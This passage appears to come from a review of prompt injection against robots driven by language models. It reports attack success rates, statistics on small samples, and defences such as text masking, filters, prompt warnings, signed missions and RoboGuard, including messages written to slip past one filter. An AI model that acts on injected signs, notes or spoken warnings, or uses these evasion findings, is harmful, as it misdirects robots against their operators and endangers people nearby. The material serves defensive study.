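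Simulators carry out the plan, but they model only the physics their designers built in. AI2-THOR has no fire or injuries, for example, so Nagaraja and colleagues infer the danger of a knife in a microwave from the robot's actions. Real robots avoid this problem, but researchers usually run fewer trials on them and often replace part of the system with manual steps, as in the humanoid test.

An attack can cause a lot of disruption without giving the attacker much control over what the robot does. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek, plain orders changed the robot's sequence of actions more than false records did, with a deviation score of 4.59 compared with 3.01. But the false records achieved the attacker's goal more often, in 47 per cent of trials compared with 32 per cent. Whether the attacker wants a particular act or just a failure can matter as much as the test platform.

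A robot can also meet a loose definition of success without any attack. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the Go2 reacted physically to more than 99 per cent of remarks, so an experimenter who counted any movement as a success could report a nearly perfect attack with almost any sentence.

Filling in the formula with P(R) from one study and P(E | R, A) from another would mean little, because each probability depends on the robot, model and goal, and the attacks that are easiest to read may not be the easiest to carry out.

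### What a few runs can establish

Small samples leave a wide range of plausible rates. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the Wilson method gives an approximate 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate:

`[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)`, with z = 1.96

In the kitchen, one robot's notice led its teammate to act wrongly in 3 of 5 runs when both shared a model call, and in 0 of 5 when they used separate calls. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals for these rates are about 23 to 88 per cent with a shared call and 0 to about 43 per cent with separate calls.

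These intervals overlap, but the two shared-call groups combined gave 8 of 10, with an interval of about 49 to 94 per cent, which does not overlap with the interval for separate calls.

DeepSeek V4 Flash followed Dorzhiev's label with fake markers in 61 of 100 runs. That many runs gives a much narrower range for the true rate, about 51 to 70 per cent. But every run used the same label, so the range covers only the variation between runs.

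Repeated tests of the same few texts can make a result look more certain than it is. Huang and colleagues replayed ten of their remarks to the G1 in 60 trials, and 71.7 per cent produced the same action as before. Treating the trials as independent gives an interval of about 59 to 81 per cent. The researchers allowed for the repeats, which widened the interval to 53 to 88 per cent.

The false-records study has the same problem, because it ran each condition three times. Its percentages are consistent with 150 trials per set-up, of which only 38 to 105 met the requirement that the robot could do the user's task. For DeepSeek in VoxPoser, the execution rate would be 16 of 38, or 42 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 58 per cent even if every trial were independent. The small differences between models in execution success are therefore not worth much attention.

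### Which models researchers have tested

Much of the evidence on signs and the kitchen robot comes from two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The false-records study used newer models, and its results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. GPT-5.6-luna resisted the attack about half the time in AI2-THOR but adopted the attacker's goal in over 90 per cent of trials in the other two set-ups.

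Huang and colleagues also connected Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model made for robots, to the G1 and Go2. They recorded 658 mismatches with it, mostly goals the model had invented. None of these came from an injection attack, but they suggest that a newer model built for robots can still infer goals that a sentence doesn't state.

There seems to be no published test of injected text on robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Researchers have used both models to control robot arms, but those studies measured skill or willingness to do dangerous things. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) is also about whether a model still refuses when it controls a robot. A model that refuses to stab a doll might still act on a notice that sends it to the wrong room.

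### Attacks outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone outside research using prompt injection to make a robot take a wrong action. The cases in the news are demonstrations. Popular Science reported a knife attack on a fake hand, but that attack used a backdoor rather than prompt injection.

The closest case in a widely used product involved smart-home devices, not a robot. Researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and SafeBreach Labs used a calendar invitation to take control of the devices through Google's Gemini assistant, according to TMCnet. The technique could operate lights, boilers and window shutters. Google responded with filters, safety improvements to its AI and extra requests for user confirmation.

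The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Robots with language-model planners are probably still uncommon in places where a stranger could leave a note. Staff could also mistake a successful attack for an ordinary planning error. If a hospital robot takes medicine to the wrong station, they may just send the robot back, and by then someone may have thrown away the note that caused the error. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the camera images and the prompt from the moment the robot changed its plan.

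## Defences and the access each one removes

Developers can keep hostile text out of the prompt, tell the model to ignore it, check the resulting plan, or restrict what the robot can do. The first two defences tend to make the robot lose useful information, because genuine labels and warnings arrive by the same routes as false ones. The other two preserve that information, but usually require someone to specify in advance what the robot may do.

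### Keeping hostile text out of the prompt

The task interface can require a login or a digital signature for every order, which takes write access away from strangers but not from someone who has stolen a password. Inside the robot, ROS 2's optional authentication similarly restricts who can send messages between components, but Dorzhiev didn't test it against the false laser readings. It probably wouldn't stop a compromised program on the robot that already has valid credentials, which is one of the attackers Dorzhiev describes.

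Spoken orders are harder to authenticate. One of the system prompts Steinberg and Gal tested instructed the model to act only on the registered operator's voice, but the model received speech as a transcript, so it had no voice to compare. False warnings still stopped the robot in 57.8 per cent of trials on average, compared with 67.6 per cent without the instruction, and two of the four models stopped more often with the instruction than without it. Software has to check who is speaking from the audio, before it is transcribed. Steinberg and Gal recommend this but haven't tested it.

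A developer can defend against malicious signs by removing writing from the camera image before the model receives it. Samarakoon and colleagues used a text-recognition program to find the writing in each photograph of their sorting table and cover it with a plain colour. None of the 5,400 attack trials succeeded. The models still sorted correctly when the note was only a friendly greeting, but none of the tasks required reading. The researchers acknowledge that a robot that fetches medicine or looks for a warehouse shelf needs the labels that this defence removes. Masking also works only on writing that the recognition program finds, and the study tested it on only twenty notes, all printed and in the same place.

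A less drastic option is to screen the text and pass on only what looks harmless. Dorzhiev's filter screens labels and transcribed speech in two stages. It first applies rules that check for phrases and formats common in attacks and block any message that names two destinations. It then sends other suspicious messages to a small language model, which classifies them as safe or malicious. If that step fails, the filter blocks the message.

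The filter stopped all the known attacks, which had succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time on average across the five models. It also let through all 20 harmless commands, but each command named a single destination. A genuine label saying a parcel has moved from one zone to the other would name two destinations, so the filter would block it.

Dorzhiev then wrote 19 messages with the filter's rules in mind and sent each one 30 times. The robot went to the wrong zone in 58 of the 570 trials (10.2 per cent), always because the rules didn't flag the wording as suspicious and so never called the second model. Two of the messages produced all 58 successes in 60 trials, so the average is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

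### Telling the model to ignore the text

A warning in the system prompt takes almost no effort to add, and the model can still read labels. Samarakoon and colleagues warned the model that the workspace might contain printed text and told it to follow only the operator's task. The table gives the attack success rates for this and the other two defences they tried.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
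|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second model call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

About half of the remaining successes on GPT-4o came from two notes, a false notice that the blue basket was out of service and a simple ban on using it. When the order stated the whole sorting rule, both notes worked every time despite the warning.

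The researchers suggest that the warning helps models that openly reject notes, such as Gemini, more than models that tend not to mention them, such as GPT-4o. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation very well, since it also seldom mentioned the notes, yet the warning stopped every attack on it. However, few attacks on Qwen had succeeded without the warning.

*PINA* tested a defence that puts a reminder of the original goal in front of each instruction. On the indoor agent with GPT-3.5, the reminder lowered the attack success rate from 75 to 68.8 per cent, a difference of one attack if there were sixteen samples, as the other rates suggest. It raised the similarity between the agent's routes and the intended ones from 29.96 to 36.08, compared with 37.95 without an attack. But path efficiency rose only from 3.56 to 5.49, still far below its level without an attack.

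The reminder may have helped less than the warning about signs because the hostile text was part of the order. It's much easier for a developer to tell a model to ignore writing in a photograph than to tell it which part of its own instructions to ignore.

#### The price of ignoring warnings

Steinberg and Gal tried six such instructions against false spoken warnings. They refer to seven defences, but one of those is the undefended prompt. The table shows their results for the five most effective phrases, averaged over four models. The last column also counts decisions in which the robot only called a person or acknowledged the warning.

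| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None: audio treated as trustworthy | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Obey only the registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check that the camera image agrees | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious, but don't stop on audio alone | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Require three signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

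The instructions prevented many stops but far fewer disruptions. InternVL3.5 is the clearest case, because it was disrupted less than 4 per cent of the time without an attack. In four-turn conversations, telling it to distrust audio cut stops from 78.2 to 16.5 per cent, but the share of disrupted turns fell only from 86 to 78.7 per cent. Qwen3-VL with the same instruction was disrupted in 98 per cent of single decisions. The attack accounted for only 31.5 points of that, so the robot apparently stalled more than half the time even without an attack.

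The more serious cost is that all four models, when told to distrust audio, responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal argue that true and false warnings are indistinguishable as text. If so, any rule that uses only the text must satisfy

`P(stop | genuine warning) = P(stop | false warning)`

A better prompt can raise or lower the two probabilities together, but separating them requires other evidence, such as the speaker's identity or a second sensor. The instruction to check the camera image was meant to use such evidence. But it can help only with hazards a camera can detect, and on InternVL3.5 it raised the share of stops from 45 to 71 per cent.

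### Checking the plan before the robot acts

Samarakoon and colleagues gave the photograph, the order and the model's plan to a fresh call of the same model, which returned the plan either unchanged or corrected. This doubles the number of model calls per plan. The second call also reads the hostile note, which may explain why the attacks that still succeeded mostly used notes that claimed authority or invoked safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for physical tasks, reports that misleading log lines can similarly sway vision-language models that judge a robot's progress.

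A checker that never receives the untrusted content avoids this problem. Gong and Deng (2026) built one for software agents, called *PlanGuard*. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the available tools, and lists the actions the request should need. PlanGuard blocks any tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the details differ from the listed action, PlanGuard uses another model call to judge whether the difference is harmless.

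They tested the defence on 1,054 cases, using an agent they had told to obey commands in the material it retrieved. The defence cut the attack success rate from 72.8 per cent to zero and wrongly flagged 1.49 per cent of harmless cases. Without a model making the final judgement, it wrongly flagged 27 to 38 per cent.

It is unclear how well this would work for a robot. A model that knows nothing about the kitchen can't list steps that depend on where things are. An attack on a robot also often uses skills the job needs anyway, such as moving to a place and picking up an object, but changes the place or the object. The fixed rule would let such an attack through to the final judgement. That judgement is also based partly on the agent's reasoning, which the injected text may have influenced.

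#### AuthGuard-R and unauthorised actions

A safety check won't stop attacks like the false notice that sends a hospital robot to the wrong nurse station. *AuthGuard-R* therefore adds a separate check that the operator authorised the action.

Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. The operator must clarify anything ambiguous in the request, then confirm and digitally sign the mission. The planner receives the task and its observations as usual but can't change the signed mission.

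Other software converts each action the planner proposes into a fixed format and records where each detail came from, such as the operator or the camera. An ordinary program, with no language model, then compares the action with the mission. The robot carries out action *a* only if

`a ∈ M(x, t)  and  Safe(x, a) = 1`

Here M(x, t) is the set of actions the signed mission permits in world state *x* at time *t*, and Safe(x, a) is the result of an independent safety check.

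The researchers first tested eleven unauthorised actions designed to be physically safe, along with seven legitimate ones. The safety check alone allowed all eighteen. With both checks, the system blocked all the unauthorised actions and allowed all the legitimate ones.

They then ran 240 trials in which hostile text appeared in untrusted observations, such as writing in the camera's view or an audio transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected change in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R blocked all 109 of the resulting actions.

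This perfect score mainly shows that the program works as designed, because the 109 cases were by definition actions that contradicted the mission, and the program's only job is to detect such contradictions. It's harder to write a mission that fully captures what the operator meant. In one early run, the mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only if its battery was low, but it left out that condition. The program accepted an unauthorised return, and rejected it only after the researchers added the condition.

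Seven legitimate actions are also too few to estimate how often the system would block legitimate actions or interrupt the operator with questions. The researchers did not test the system on a robot or in a simulator, and they leave that testing to future work.

In the kitchen, a mission limited to the food and the fridge would have ruled out breaking the mug or putting a knife in the microwave. It wouldn't have helped when the robot delivered nothing after a false report that the fridge was faulty, because an authorisation check can block actions but can't make the robot complete its task.

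### Limiting what the robot can do

Some defences are meant to hold even if an attacker controls everything the planner proposes. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed one called RoboGuard. A developer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's prompt, reads these rules along with the robot's current map of places and objects. It turns them into specific constraints, for instance that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. An ordinary program then tests the plan against all the constraints together:

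`φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ_n`

Each φ is the constraint derived from one rule, and ∧ means "and". If the plan violates any constraint, the program substitutes a plan that complies. The researchers prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. The remaining failures come from wrong or missing constraints, for example when the second model doesn't recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

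Tests of RoboGuard used a GPT-4o planner and seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the jailbreaks always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it, across 35 harmful requests. Removing the second model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent in one set of simulated environments.

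Each check takes one model call and about 4,300 tokens. The researchers point out that an attacker needed 15 calls and at least 20,000 tokens to produce a jailbreak against the protected robot. But the attacker may be able to reuse a successful prompt, while a check has to run each time the robot plans.

These were jailbreaks in the user's request, so they are only indirect evidence about injected signs. The second model is shielded from the request but still reads the map, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail. False records of objects and places, like those that hijacked planners in AI2-THOR, are therefore a more direct threat to RoboGuard. The rules in these tests covered physical harm, privacy and hazardous areas, so RoboGuard would have allowed a delivery to the wrong room.

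Newer designs apply checks at several stages. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which first decides whether to authorise a task and then monitors the plan against a formal contract. The checks draw on international safety standards for machinery and personal-care robots, and their evaluation covered 230 tasks.

*LEASH* (2026) checks the robot's goal, checks each proposed action, and checks again just before the robot releases or pours something. The third check is the final chance to prevent something the robot can't undo. The second and third checks can't end a task, so after a false alarm the planner proposes something else. Both were right on 98 to 100 per cent of labelled examples, but this figure doesn't measure resistance to an attacker.

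The simplest limits don't involve language. If a controller caps the arm's speed and force, an attacker can't raise the cap with words. Liu and colleagues' survey also lists a 2025 method, tested in simulation, that uses reachability analysis to calculate the states a robot could get into. Ordinary software permissions are not a substitute because, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes, a program can stay within its permissions and still command an unsafe motion. Physical limits are coarse, though, and a robot can break a mug or misdeliver medicine while moving slowly and gently.

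### Must a robot in public heed strangers?

Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication can protect robots in public places. It can work at home, where a smart speaker obeys a known set of people, but a robot in a street or a disaster zone will meet strangers whose instructions it should follow. Their example is a road worker who directs traffic with a sign but isn't registered with the approaching car. They object to filtering out text for the same reason. In their view, the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. However, if the planner makes that judgement, an attacker can try to influence the judgement too.

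*AuthGuard-R* authenticates only changes to the mission, so the planner can still use information from signs. If a notice says that a corridor is closed, the robot can take another permitted route without knowing who wrote the notice. If the notice gives a new destination, the robot can stop, ask the operator or wait for a newly signed mission. By the same reasoning, a car could stop for any road worker's sign, because stopping doesn't change the destination its passengers chose.

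The harder case is a road worker who waves the car into the oncoming lane, which traffic rules normally forbid. A developer could authorise this in advance on certain conditions, such as a low speed and sensors that show the lane is empty. The car would then check those conditions before following a sign. In the test of *CHAI* on a small vehicle, requiring a clear lane would have defeated the sign, because another vehicle was blocking the way.

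This reply works better for orders than for false facts. The drone that a false sign led onto a debris-covered roof had to choose between two roofs, and a signed mission would presumably have allowed either. Only an independent check of the roof would have helped. If a robot stops for anyone, an attacker can also immobilise it with false alarms. The objection therefore still holds for factual claims, but it does not justify letting a stranger's sign change the mission.

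### Tests against attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that the researchers hadn't adapted to the defence. A real attacker might learn how the defence works and look for something it misses. Researchers tried some form of adapted attack on four defences, including the separate model calls that stopped hostile text from spreading between kitchen robots.

| Defence | What the attacker adapted to | Attack success |
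|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | The protected robot's responses, and in some tests its map and constraints | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| Two-stage filter (Dorzhiev) | The filter's rules | 10.2% |
| Signed missions (*AuthGuard-R*) | The planner's replies | 0 of 120 trials |
| Separate model calls (Nagaraja and colleagues) | The planner's subtask list and memory | A teammate acted wrongly in 1 of 5 runs |

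RoboGuard had the most demanding test. Attacks succeeded least often (2.5 per cent) when the attacker could observe only the guard's inputs and outputs, and most often (5.2 per cent) when the attacker could also read the guard's constraints and the map.

In the adaptive trials of AuthGuard-R, a second model read the planner's reply and then rewrote the injected text, so the attacker adapted to the planner but not to the authorisation check. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injection in 18.3 per cent of trials with fixed wording and 20 per cent with rewriting, while the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 83.3 to 60 per cent.

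Liu and colleagues also call their reminder test adaptive, but they don't describe repeating the search for attack wording after adding the reminder to the target. Gong and Deng used a benchmark's existing attacks, and Steinberg and Gal used the same short phrases against every prompt. The 0.3 per cent success rate on Gemini applies only to Samarakoon and colleagues' twenty notes, which nobody had rewritten to overcome the warning.
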